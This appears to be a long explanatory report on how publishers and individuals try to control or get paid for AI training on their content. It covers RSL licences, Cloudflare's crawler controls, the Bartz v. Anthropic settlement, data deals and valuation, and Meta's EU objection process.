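A complete file wraps these lines in an outer `<rsl>` tag. The slash after "url" covers the whole site. The first licence lets search engines index the essays and show links and short excerpts. The second lets a developer train on them for 1.5 cents per page fetched, a price taken from one of the specification's examples. Neither licence permits "ai-input", so chatbots and AI search summaries may not use the essays. The vocabulary builds on Cloudflare's Content Signals and adds terms such as "ai-all", which covers every AI use.

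The teacher could also limit a licence to certain countries or to users such as schools. If two terms conflict, the narrower one applies, and a prohibition overrides a permission of the same scope. A licence with no payment tag counts as free, even if the owner only forgot to add one.

Crawlers find the file through a "License:" line in robots.txt, a header sent with each page, or a tag in the page's code. A photographer can embed the licence in an image file. A hosting company can also write one licence and point all its customers' sites to it, which would be another form of delegated consent. Developers must check for changes at least every 30 days unless the file sets a different period.

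### Paying per crawl, per training run or per answer

RSL 1.0 has eight payment types. "Free" asks for nothing and "attribution" asks for a credit and a link. "Contribution", developed with Creative Commons, asks for a good-faith donation of money or help. The other five involve a fee and differ in what triggers it. Suppose that in one year a developer fetches the plum-tree essay twice, trains three models on it and draws on it for 400 chatbot answers:

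| Payment type | When the developer pays | Payments in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Once | 1 |
| Subscription | Every billing period | 12, if monthly |
| Crawl | Each time it fetches the page | 2 |
| Training | Each time it trains on the page | 3 |
| Use | Each time the page contributes to an answer | 400 |

Under her 1.5-cent crawl licence, the teacher would earn three cents.

A website can count crawls because each one is a request to its server. Training and answering happen inside the developer's systems, so a publisher who charges for these uses has to rely on the developer's reports. An RSL licence can require such reports, and a developer who cannot supply them must treat the use as unlicensed. In October 2026 SPUR, the publishers' coalition, released a standard for these reports that tracks how AI systems retrieve, use and cite content (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *SPUR releases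 AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*). The standard makes the reports comparable, but the developer still writes them.

### The RSL Collective

No developer would negotiate with the teacher over three cents, so the RSL Collective, a non-profit, acts as a collecting society, much as ASCAP does for American songwriters. An AI company pays one fee for a blanket licence to the members' content, and the collective keeps a percentage for its costs and pays the rest to members. An RSL file can specify a shared licence, and accepting that licence once gives a developer access to every site whose file specifies it.

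Members pay no dues and can leave at any time. They can also make their own deals, according to John Boyden, the collective's head of partnerships, who is quoted in *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026). Boyden, who is recruiting publishers, calls AI licensing a $100 billion opportunity and says most publishers' compensation today is "effectively zero".

In November 2026, the collective renamed itself the Internet Licensing Collective and announced Yahoo as its first paying customer. Yahoo will use members' content in Scout, its AI search engine. The fee depends on revenue, so publishers would receive more if Scout grew (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). Doug Leeds, the collective's co-founder, would not say how much Yahoo pays.

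The collective divides the fee according to how much of a publisher's content an answer uses and whether the answer credits the publisher. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) quotes an example in which a publisher whose article only helped to check a fact might earn less than the Associated Press would for detailed election results shown under its name.

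Yahoo is an atypical buyer because it was among RSL's first supporters and one of its employees helped edit the specification. Its licence also covers answers in Scout, so it does not show that any developer will pay for training through the collective.

### Many sellers, one buyer

Publishers have joined quickly. The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *RSL AI Licensing 1.0 Now an Official Industry Standard with New Capabilities* (2025) lists more than 1,500 endorsers, including the Associated Press, the Guardian and Stack Overflow. By November 2026 the collective had more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and platforms, according to its press release, quoted in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). Both numbers come from RSL's own organisations, and neither shows how many licence files exist, because an organisation can endorse the standard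 without publishing one.

Large AI developers have not followed Yahoo, which became the collective's first licensee on 12 November 2026. As of early December, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do not appear to have promised to obey RSL files or pay under them.

A large membership may not be enough to make AI companies pay for training. One Danish collective represents almost all of the country's news industry, including the public broadcaster. It has interim agreements with Google, Bing and other search engines for the excerpts in search results, but none with OpenAI. Karen Rønde, its chief executive, told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that OpenAI and Google do not dispute having trained on its members' content, but "they will not pay for it". The collective announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026.

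### How a network refuses a bot or names a price

A delivery network such as Cloudflare, Akamai or Fastly answers requests on a website's behalf, so it can inspect each one before releasing a page. When a bot requests a page, the network identifies the bot, checks the site owner's settings, and then sends the page, refuses the request, or replies with "402 Payment Required", a standard web status code. The 402 reply can include a link to the site's RSL licence.

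Cloudflare used this code for Pay Per Crawl, which it opened as a private test on 1 July 2025. The owner chooses which crawlers to charge and sets a flat fee per request, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI game-changer?* (2025). The crawler accepts the price in a header, a short field sent with its request. Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025) says that Cloudflare then delivers the page and confirms the charge. Dataconomy explains that both sides need Cloudflare accounts and that Cloudflare bills the AI company and passes the money to the publisher.

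On the same day, Cloudflare (2025) announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they had permission or paid. A year later it gave all its customers, including those on the free plan, separate controls for three kinds of bot. Search bots build an index, Agent bots fetch pages in real time for a person, and Training bots collect text for models.

Googlebot, Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot do not fit this division because they collect pages for both search and training. Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* in July 2026 that Cloudflare would apply the strictest relevant rule to such crawlers from 15 September. Southern (2026) pointed out the next day, in *Cloudflare's AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot*, that a site that blocked training would then have blocked Googlebot as well.

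Cloudflare changed the plan before that date. In August it introduced a tool that writes a site's robots.txt from its Cloudflare settings. It also began to block mixed crawlers from sites that disallow training if their operators disclosed too little, according to Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*. On 15 September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced an "Accountable" label for mixed crawlers, developed with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, sets out the four options that site owners now have for training:

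| Setting | Training-only crawlers, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's | Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | Blocked | Admitted for search, with a no-training rule in robots.txt |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked | Blocked, so the site may drop out of search results |

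Cloudflare's "Disallow AI Training" setting blocks OpenAI's training crawler but only asks Google not to train on the page. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple already honour such requests, and that Microsoft's support for the robots.txt rule is due in early 2027. Mixed crawlers matter because they do much of the crawling, 36.6% in a Cloudflare chart that *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* reproduces, compared with 51.8% for crawlers that only collect training data.

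Rijo reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, while fewer than 1% refuse search. The 17% figure is far above the opt-out rates in Lawenda's survey, which could not detect blocking inside a network. The two sources cover different sets of sites, and some of Cloudflare's customers may never have chosen the setting, because the company has blocked AI crawlers by default since 2025.

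### Revenue so far

Neither Cloudflare nor any publisher appears to have disclosed how much money Pay Per Crawl has earned. The nearest figure comes from Will Allen, a Cloudflare vice-president, who said in December 2025 that its customers sent more than a billion "402" replies, which demand payment, a day. If crawlers had paid a tenth of a cent for each, publishers would have earned over $1 million a day, and Cloudflare would have had good reason to advertise it.

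In July 2026 Cloudflare moved on to Pay Per Use, which pays publishers when their content contributes to an AI answer. According to The Next Web (2026), its first partners were Ceramic.ai and You.com, AI search firms much smaller than Google or OpenAI. Like the Yahoo agreement, Pay Per Use covers AI answers but not training.

Amazon and Microsoft are trying marketplaces where many publishers can offer their content to AI products. Neither company appears to have published what its marketplace pays. ProRata, a smaller company, builds a search box for publishers' websites that answers readers' questions from licensed articles. It told the Reuters Institute that it gives half of the advertising revenue to the publishers whose text the answer used. More than 150 publications had installed the search box, but ProRata gave no revenue figures.

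Estimates of the potential market are much larger. Mather Economics, which analyses publishers' businesses, estimated in November 2026 that collective licences could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. It based this on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and a model of how training data improves AI systems. The estimate is of what content might be worth to developers, who have so far been able to get most of it without a licence.

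Free or cheap alternatives also keep prices down. Scraping and grounding services such as Exa and Parallel give out free credits, and Alex Springer, SPUR's technical lead, told Digiday that a company can get articles this way much faster than it could negotiate permission, as Abu-Fadel reports.

### What makes a licence binding

An RSL file on its own is only a statement of terms. In *Controlling the Machines* (Sweeting, 2026), Paul Sweeting argues that the law can compel people and institutions, but machines follow only code, so rightholders have to control the code. With RSL's optional controls, the owner can require a crawler to obtain a digital token from a licence server before it fetches anything, or encrypt the files so that only licensed users can open them. The teacher's file uses neither, so a crawler that ignored it would still receive the page.

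An RSL file may still matter in court. Under the specification, a crawler that ignores a licence breaches the site's terms of service, but a judge would have to decide whether its operator had ever accepted them. In *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing*, Crowell & Moring doubts that RSL licences are enforceable and warns that collective licensing could raise competition-law problems. Other publishers are trying to create a contract through their website terms. According to Ponsford's *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (2026), they have added search-only clauses and plan to bill AI companies for scraping and sue those that do not pay. In the EU, an RSL file that prohibits training could also serve as a machine-readable reservation of rights, if the courts accept the format or the Commission includes it in its planned list.

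RSL's backers reply that the large networks will enforce it. Boyden says Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly have signed up to use the standard to check crawlers. But a network can charge or refuse only the bots it recognises, and some bots identify themselves as ordinary browsers, as xAI's fetchers did in tests by Chen and colleagues. Lee and Becker, who work for Cloudflare, admit that Google's advantage gives newer companies a reason to evade detection. They propose rewarding bots that identify themselves. A bot that abuses its access can lose its "Verified" status on every site that uses Cloudflare, which they consider a strong deterrent.

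That deterrent depends on Cloudflare's size, which also raises the worry that a few networks could become gatekeepers. Cloudflare decides which bots count as Verified or Accountable and sets the defaults for sites whose owners don't choose their own settings. It also handles payments between publishers and AI companies and sells bot protection, so it has a commercial interest in the system it is building. Cloudflare replies that owners can change any default and that it is making verification more open. RSL works with several networks, so a publisher can keep its licence when it switches between them.

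Google has more bargaining power than Cloudflare here because most websites need search traffic. Cloudflare threatened to block Googlebot from sites that refused training, but 11 weeks later it offered those sites a setting that lets Googlebot in. Small crawler operators lack that bargaining power. Lee and Becker acknowledge that their system may not work for those who cannot risk being identifiable. A student's research crawler or a new search engine would have to satisfy Cloudflare to get default access to a fifth of the web.

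## What training data is worth: licensing deals and the Anthropic settlement

Machine-readable licences let publishers set a price, but hardly any developer has agreed to pay one for training. Lawsuits and private deals give a better idea of what training data is worth. The largest known payment is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit that three authors brought in 2024 over the books used to train Claude.

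### About $3,000 a book

Judge William Alsup's 2025 fair-use order in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic acquired books. The company downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate collections in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 it asked major publishers about licences, let the talks lapse, and bought millions of printed books instead, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

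Alsup held that training was fair use, because it served a very different purpose from reading a book and nobody alleged that Claude had given users infringing text. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since each scan replaced a paper copy. Keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, and he ordered a trial on that claim. He then certified a class of other copyright owners, but only for the piracy. The $1.5 billion settlement therefore resolves a dispute about how Anthropic obtained the books.

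The penalty for piracy explains the settlement's price better than the books' usefulness does. US courts can award from $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work, depending largely on whether the infringement was deliberate. The settlement covers 482,460 works, so the minimum was about $360 million, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* puts the maximum at more than $70 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. The settlement pays the same amount for every title, regardless of how much it improved Claude.

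The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* reports that owners claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3%, compared with about 10% in a typical class action. By contrast, very few Californians have joined the state's data-deletion platform. The comparison is loose because one publisher can claim thousands of titles, but it suggests that people respond when an administrator writes to them and offers money.

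ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval on 20 July. The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website scheduled the first payments for the week of 23 November. Each is $2,203.56 per work, about 70% of an implied total of roughly $3,150. The remaining 30% or so depends on a last payment that Anthropic owes within 30 days of its stock-market listing in mid-November. Lawyers' fees come out of the fund first, and are about $101.5 million according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. For most trade books, the author and publisher split the money equally by default, so an author gets about $1,575 per work.

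Many authors whose books Anthropic pirated get nothing from the settlement. A book qualified only if it had a standard book number and its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The owner also had to have registered it either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. If the retired teacher had written a gardening book that nobody registered, she would have no claim, even if Anthropic had downloaded it and trained on it. The publisher Macmillan has offered to compensate authors whose books it failed to register.

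### What developers may do without paying

Because Anthropic settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling on training. The Authors Guild notes that the ruling applies only to the three named plaintiffs, not to the rest of the class. Other courts have considered different facts.

| Case | What the developer did | Ruling | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Trained Claude on pirated and purchased books | Training was fair use; the pirated library was not | Settlement approved, July 2026 |
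| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Trained Llama on 13 authors' books | Fair use, on a record without evidence of market harm | Claims about sharing pirated files continued in September 2026 |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Used a rival's legal summaries to train a search tool | Not fair use | Affirmed on appeal, September 2026 |
| *ANI v. OpenAI* (India) | Allegedly trained ChatGPT on a news agency's reports | None by the end of 2025 | Before the Delhi High Court |

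Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey* two days after Alsup's order. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found Meta's use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on harm to their market, and they had no evidence of it. The judges disagreed about whether a flood of competing AI-generated books would count as market harm. Alsup dismissed the worry, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria thought it could defeat a fair-use defence in a case with better evidence.

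The *Kadrey* plaintiffs asked Chhabria for permission to appeal in June 2026, citing divergent rulings, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. The case continues over file sharing. Meta downloaded books through BitTorrent, which uploads pieces of a file to other users during a download. Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* reports that Meta considers those uploads part of the same fair use.

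Ross Intelligence lost because it copied from a company it wanted to replace. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each judgment. Ross's contractors wrote memos by turning thousands of headnotes into questions, pairing each question with passages from judgments, and labelling how well each passage answered it. Ross trained its search tool on about 25,000 of these memos, then advertised the tool against Westlaw. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and upheld the finding that copying 2,243 headnotes was not fair use.

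The Third Circuit's decision in Thomson Reuters v. Ross was the first US appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group, argues that the reasoning threatens chatbot developers. But Ross's tool returned passages from existing judgments instead of generating text, and it competed directly with the source of its training data. The reasoning applies less well to a chatbot trained on millions of unrelated books, though it might apply just as well to one trained on a legal publisher's notes and sold to lawyers. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the headnotes should not have been protected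 at all under the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when there are only a few ways to state an idea.

India has no open-ended fair use exception, only fair dealing for listed purposes, including private research, criticism and news reporting. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in November 2024, and the court has to decide whether training fits any of these purposes. If it does not, developers could need permission for material they can use freely in the United States.

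These rulings limit what a licence can cost. Alsup accepted that a market for training licences might develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to exploit it. Under his ruling, a developer that buys a second-hand book and scans it owes the author nothing. Anthropic spent "many millions of dollars" on millions of books, which suggests a price of a few dollars to tens of dollars each. A publisher who asks for thousands of dollars per book has to offer more than the text, such as clean files or protection against a lawsuit.

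### Who buys, who sells and who gets paid

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas catalogued 78 data deals from 2020 to 2025, using announcements, company filings and press reports, and gave details of 24. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) contains a similar list of 73 deals. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of these 73, and no other named buyer had more than six. News was the most common material, with 26 deals, followed by images, academic work and users' posts.

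Some of the disclosed prices are:

| Seller | Buyer | Material | Price | Share for the creators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | News archive and current articles | Over $250 million for five years, partly in credits | None |
| Reddit | Google | Users' posts | About $60 million a year | None |
| New York Times | Amazon | News, recipes and sport | $20–25 million a year | None |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | Non-fiction books | $5,000 per title | Half |
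| Le Monde | OpenAI, Perplexity | News | Undisclosed | 25% to journalists |
| Freepik | Unnamed AI firms | About 200 million stock images | 2–4 cents per image | None |
| Video makers | OpenAI, Meta | Unpublished footage | $1–4 per minute | Paid directly |

Of the 73 deals in Jia and colleagues' list, 57 disclose no amount, and the other 16 total $677.3 million. Only six mention sharing revenue with the people who made the data, and only one of those has a public figure, $2,500, which matches the author's half of the HarperCollins fee. The paper concludes that creators' royalties round to zero. That is true of the disclosed money, but the amounts paid in the other deals are not public.

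Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that seven of their 24 detailed deals pay the original creators, and write that the other 17 reward only intermediaries. But their table marks only nine deals as paying creators nothing, and several as unclear or partial. A few deals are not sales of creators' work, such as Salesforce's purchase of a software company. The list also includes the Anthropic settlement, which pays authors.

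Even so, large payments rarely reach writers. According to Jia and colleagues, Reddit had earned $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Reddit's terms of service allowed this. Developers would also rather sign one contract with Reddit than millions with its users, so the company that holds the data negotiates and keeps the fee.

### Selling the same text again

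A publisher can license the same archive to many buyers. Economists call such goods nonrival. Shutterstock sold access to its stock images to Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple in deals worth $25–30 million each. Most of the licences that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined are non-exclusive, and exclusive ones cost more.

Because data can be reused, a seller with something unusual can sell it to every developer. Reuse lowers prices for ordinary text, because competing sellers can each supply another copy at almost no cost and so have a reason to undercut one another. Free collections such as Common Crawl's archive push prices down further.

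A developer also cannot judge an archive's quality without reading it, and once it has a copy it has less reason to pay. A sample shows only part of the contents and does not show whether the seller holds the rights. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that this makes brokers essential and keeps most deals private and individually negotiated. Another complication is that part of News Corp's payment is credit for OpenAI's services, which is worth less to a seller who would rather use another company's model.

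### What a buyer loses without a source

The most a developer should pay for a source is the income it would lose without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer can buy a newspaper's archive (A), a news agency's archive covering most of the same events (B), and a set of worked medical cases (C). A or B alone would add $60 million to the developer's income, but the two together would add only $70 million because they overlap. C would add $30 million whatever else the developer has, so all three are worth $100 million.

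The leave-one-out value of a source is the value of the whole collection minus its value without that source:

```
A: 100 − 90 = 10
B: 100 − 90 = 10
C: 100 − 70 = 30
```

A and B have low leave-one-out values because each can replace the other. The three values add up to $50 million, half of what the collection earns. A developer that already has B would pay at most $10 million for A, although the news in A is worth $60 million to a developer that has neither.

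The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides the whole amount. It assumes that the sources arrive one at a time, credits each with what it adds on arrival, and averages the result over every possible order:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 60 | 30 |
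| C, A, B | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| **Average** | **35** | **35** | **30** |

The Shapley values add up to $100 million, and A and B get equal shares because they contribute equally. This makes them attractive for dividing a shared royalty fund, but a developer has no reason to offer A $35 million if walking away from the deal would cost it only $10 million.

The rule also rewards copying. If two identical archives are together worth $60 million, each gets $30 million. If the owner of one enters it again under another name, each of the three copies gets $20 million, and that owner collects $40 million. A fund that used Shapley values would have to detect duplicates and check who owned what.

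Measuring the values takes a lot of computation, because a developer would have to train a model on every combination of sources. Three sources have eight combinations, counting the empty one, and twenty have more than a million. Jia and colleagues suggest training small models on samples and extrapolating to large ones, but they list as an open problem whether such estimates hold for other kinds of data and more complex tasks.

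The difference between one source and many also came up in *Bartz*. Anthropic argued that losing the sale of a single book was too small an effect to consider. Alsup replied that the court had to ask what would happen if everyone who planned a fair use could take books without paying.

### Nine cents for an essay

Now suppose that AI companies agreed to pay everyone whose text they used. As a purely hypothetical figure, let them put $1 billion a year into a fund, more than all the disclosed payments in Jia and colleagues' list, several of which cover more than one year. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put the supply of public internet text at around 15 trillion tokens. If the fund paid the same for every token, the teacher's essay on plum trees, at 1,300 tokens, would earn about nine cents a year:

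```
$1,000,000,000 ÷ 15,000,000,000,000 tokens = $0.0000667 per token
$0.0000667 × 1,300 tokens = $0.087
```

She would earn less than $9 for a hundred essays. The fund would need about $1.15 trillion a year to pay her $100 for one essay. Sending nine cents to each author would probably cost more than nine cents, so a fund like this would make sense only if it paid large groups of authors together.

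Book deals pay far more per token than the hypothetical fund would. A 100,000-word book has about 133,000 tokens and would earn roughly $9 a year from the fund, compared with $5,000 from Microsoft's deal with HarperCollins. At Microsoft's rate, the plum-tree essay would be worth about $49. Paying that rate for all 15 trillion tokens would cost about $560 billion, so the price of a selected book is a poor guide to what a developer could pay for the whole web.

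### Why archives, fresh news and experts earn more

Large archives earn more partly because one contract covers millions of pages. Negotiating with a blog costs about as much as negotiating with News Corp, and only News Corp's archive is valuable enough to justify the cost. A publisher can also supply articles from behind its paywall, with reliable dates and author names, and promise not to sue.

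A developer can replace one newspaper's 2015 articles with another's, but an archive can't supply new information such as this morning's election result. A chatbot that answers questions about current events needs new articles every day, so a publisher can charge a recurring fee. Amazon's deal with the New York Times covers summaries for its assistant Alexa as well as training.

Experts earn the most per word because developers pay them for text that nobody else has. Mercor, which connects AI laboratories with specialists, had annualized revenue of about $450 million in 2025. That is more than seven times what Google pays for Reddit's posts, although Mercor keeps part of its revenue. Developers use the experts' work mostly for post-training, which uses so little text that each example matters much more than a page of web text.

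In the earlier example, the worked medical cases have a leave-one-out value equal to their full value, while the plum-tree essay has one near zero because many other gardeners have explained how to prune a plum tree.

### Bargaining together

Sellers whose work overlaps can gain by negotiating as a group. In the example, the newspaper and the news agency are worth $10 million each to a developer that can get the other. If they sell only as a pair, the developer loses $70 million by refusing both. The owner of the medical cases would gain little by joining, since nothing else can replace those cases.

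The pair has to stay together, which is difficult. Suppose they ask for $50 million and split it equally. The developer would keep $20 million of the $70 million in value. The news agency could then offer its archive alone, which is worth $60 million to the developer, for $35 million. The agency would earn $10 million more than under the joint deal, and the developer would keep $5 million more. The newspaper would be left with something worth only $10 million to the developer. The collective behind Really Simple Licensing cannot prevent this because it lets members make their own deals. A stricter collective could forbid separate deals, but competition authorities might treat it as a cartel.

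A group also has to hold something that developers cannot lawfully use without permission. If Judge Alsup's view prevails in the United States, authors who jointly refuse to license their published books can still expect developers to buy and scan them. Groups are in a stronger position under EU law because their members can reserve their rights. Even so, Denmark's news collective failed to reach a deal with OpenAI.

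People who hold no copyright worth licensing can still organise a data strike, in which contributors jointly stop supplying data or delete what they have supplied. Programmers tried a small one in May 2024, after the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI. Some deleted or defaced their best answers, but the site restored them and suspended accounts. The programmers also could not withdraw the open licence on their answers, and public datasets already contained copies.

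A strike by ordinary writers would have to be enormous to affect a large model. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas cite research finding that performance rises with the size of the dataset raised to a power between 0.3 and 0.5. With a power of 0.4, a developer that lost 1% of its text would lose about 0.4% of its performance. One per cent of 15 trillion tokens is about 115 million essays like the teacher's. The estimate assumes that the missing text is typical of the rest and that a rule found on smaller datasets holds at this size. As with opt-outs, a loss concentrated in one subject or small language would do more damage.

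Developers can also replace some of the missing text by generating synthetic text with a model they already have, or by distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Either method can pass on what an earlier model learned from the strikers' work without copying that work again. In the example, if synthetic text could supply $50 million of the $70 million that the two news archives add, a joint refusal would cost the developer only $20 million. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think synthetic data cannot fully replace real data for unusual cases and new subjects. Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have trained without the authors' books, or without any books, by spending more on staff writers, engineers and electricity. That extra cost is roughly the most that a collective of authors could hope to charge.

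Collective bargaining has worked better inside publishing companies. Le Monde's journalists got their 25% share through union pressure on the newspaper, which needs them to write the next day's edition. Reddit's users have no comparable contract to renegotiate, and the teacher, who publishes on her own, has no employer to bargain with.

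## Personal posts and chats: Meta's European opt-out and chatbot settings

Most people have no archive to license and no robots.txt file to edit. They write on social networks and in chatbots, where the company that stores the text can train on it without a crawler. If they object, they have to rely on data-protection law and whatever settings the company offers. Meta's use of Facebook and Instagram posts has tested both in Europe.

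### Meta's plan, the pause and the start

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that it planned to train its language model on public posts by European adults. Meta notified users in June and offered a form for objecting before the new policy took effect on 26 June. The campaign group noyb, founded by the privacy activist Max Schrems, complained to regulators in 11 countries. The Norwegian Consumer Council, in *Legal complaint against Metas use of personal content for AI training* (2024), accused Meta of deliberately making refusal cumbersome through deceptive design and vague wording. The Irish regulator also had concerns, and Meta paused the plan in June.

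In September the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for an opinion on AI models. The board's opinion of 17 December 2024 set out criteria for regulators and accepted that a company's legitimate interest can justify training on personal data, but it did not rule on Meta's plan.

Meta then revised its plan and announced on 14 April 2025 that training would begin on 27 May. *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes Meta made after the Data Protection Commission's recommendations. Users got clearer notices, more time and a simpler in-app objection form. Meta also added filters and removed some identifying details from the data. The regulator did not forbid the training, but told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well these measures worked.

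A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent ban. The court refused on 23 May, and Meta started training on schedule four days later.

### Legitimate interest instead of consent

Under the GDPR, consent is one of several legal grounds for using personal data. Cole's *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (2026) makes the common mistake of saying that explicit consent is required. Meta relies on legitimate interest, as OpenAI does. People whose data a company uses on this ground can object at any time under Article 21, but the company may expect reasons that relate to their situation and may refuse if it has compelling grounds. On Meta's form, however, giving reasons is optional, and an objection takes effect once Meta confirms it, according to *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) by HmbBfDI, Hamburg's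 data-protection authority.

The Cologne judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an assistant adapted to regional customs. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), Meta supported its need for the posts by credibly showing that it had considered alternatives such as synthetic data and found them less suitable. Because the proceedings were urgent, Meta only had to show that this was more likely than not.

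In balancing that interest against users' rights, the court gave weight to the posts already being public. But it found that users could have expected AI training only for what they posted from 26 June 2024, the date Meta had given in its first announcement. The judges still allowed Meta to use older posts, largely because users could hide them or object. The objection form is therefore part of the legal case for training without consent, and that case would be weaker if the form failed in practice.

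Sensitive data was harder to justify because the GDPR generally bans the use of information about matters such as health or religion, and the court was certain that the training data would contain some. An exception covers what people have plainly made public about themselves, but not what others post about them. The judges held that when others post the information, the ban takes effect only once the person concerned asks Meta to remove it. They took this idea from a 2019 ruling on search engines, reasoning that otherwise nobody could train a generative model on mass data in the EU. They also accepted that the court hearing a full trial might have to refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

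### The case for consent

Campaigners argue that legitimate interest depends partly on what people could expect, and that people could not have expected years of their social media activity to be used for AI training. The Norwegian council (Forbrukerrådet, 2025) made this argument in a letter to Meta. The court agreed about the older posts, so the disagreement is over whether a right to object makes up for the lack of expectation. It does so only for people who hear about the right before training, because a later objection does not change a trained model.

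Meta told noyb it was "fully compliant with EU data protection rules", according to Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025). The Cologne court thought developers could seldom get consent for large datasets with reasonable effort. That argument is weaker for Meta than for a company that scrapes the web, because Meta can message every user whose posts it wants. It is much stronger when applied to people mentioned in those posts, some of whom have never had an account.

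In *AI hot mess*, an account of the case, law professor Pesch (2025) argues that the judges relied too heavily on the Irish regulator's statement, which appeared the night before the hearing and cited no provision of the GDPR. They also relied on informal statements from a Meta manager. Two people who attended the hearing, one of them involved on the consumer organisation's side, told Pesch that the court had expressed the opposite view there.

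Hamburg's regulator announced at the hearing that it would act against Meta, then dropped the plan after the ruling. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected a Dutch foundation's request for a ban because the matter was no longer urgent. Neither ruling followed a full trial, which PwC notes could end differently.

EU governments now want the GDPR itself to let companies process personal data to develop and run AI on the ground of legitimate interest. Their joint position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026), includes a new Article 88bis that would allow this. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that companies already do this, though it is disputed whether it is legal. The governments had opposed such an article in April, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

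People would keep the right to object under the proposal. noyb's *AI* (2026) says this is no real safeguard, because the right would apply anyway, and calls the change a "digital expropriation" that would make AI processing lawful almost automatically. That may go too far, since the proposed article refers to the existing legitimate-interest rule, which requires a balancing test. noyb also writes that Germany supported the text, but Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027 and then has to negotiate with the member states.

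### What an objection covers

Suppose the retired teacher has a Facebook account and objected on 20 May 2025, a week before training began. In June a friend, who has not objected, publishes a photo of her with the caption "Back among the plum trees, three weeks after her hip operation".

Meta may train on the photograph and the caption. The teacher's objection covers what she publishes from her own account, but this post is on her friend's account. According to Fortune's *European users' public content and conversations will be used by Meta* (2025), Meta said in 2025 that it could still use information about people who have objected if they appear in someone else's public image or another person mentions them. Meta removes direct identifiers such as names and telephone numbers, but nobody in the Cologne case disputed that the remaining data is not fully anonymous. The caption also reveals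 something about the teacher's health.

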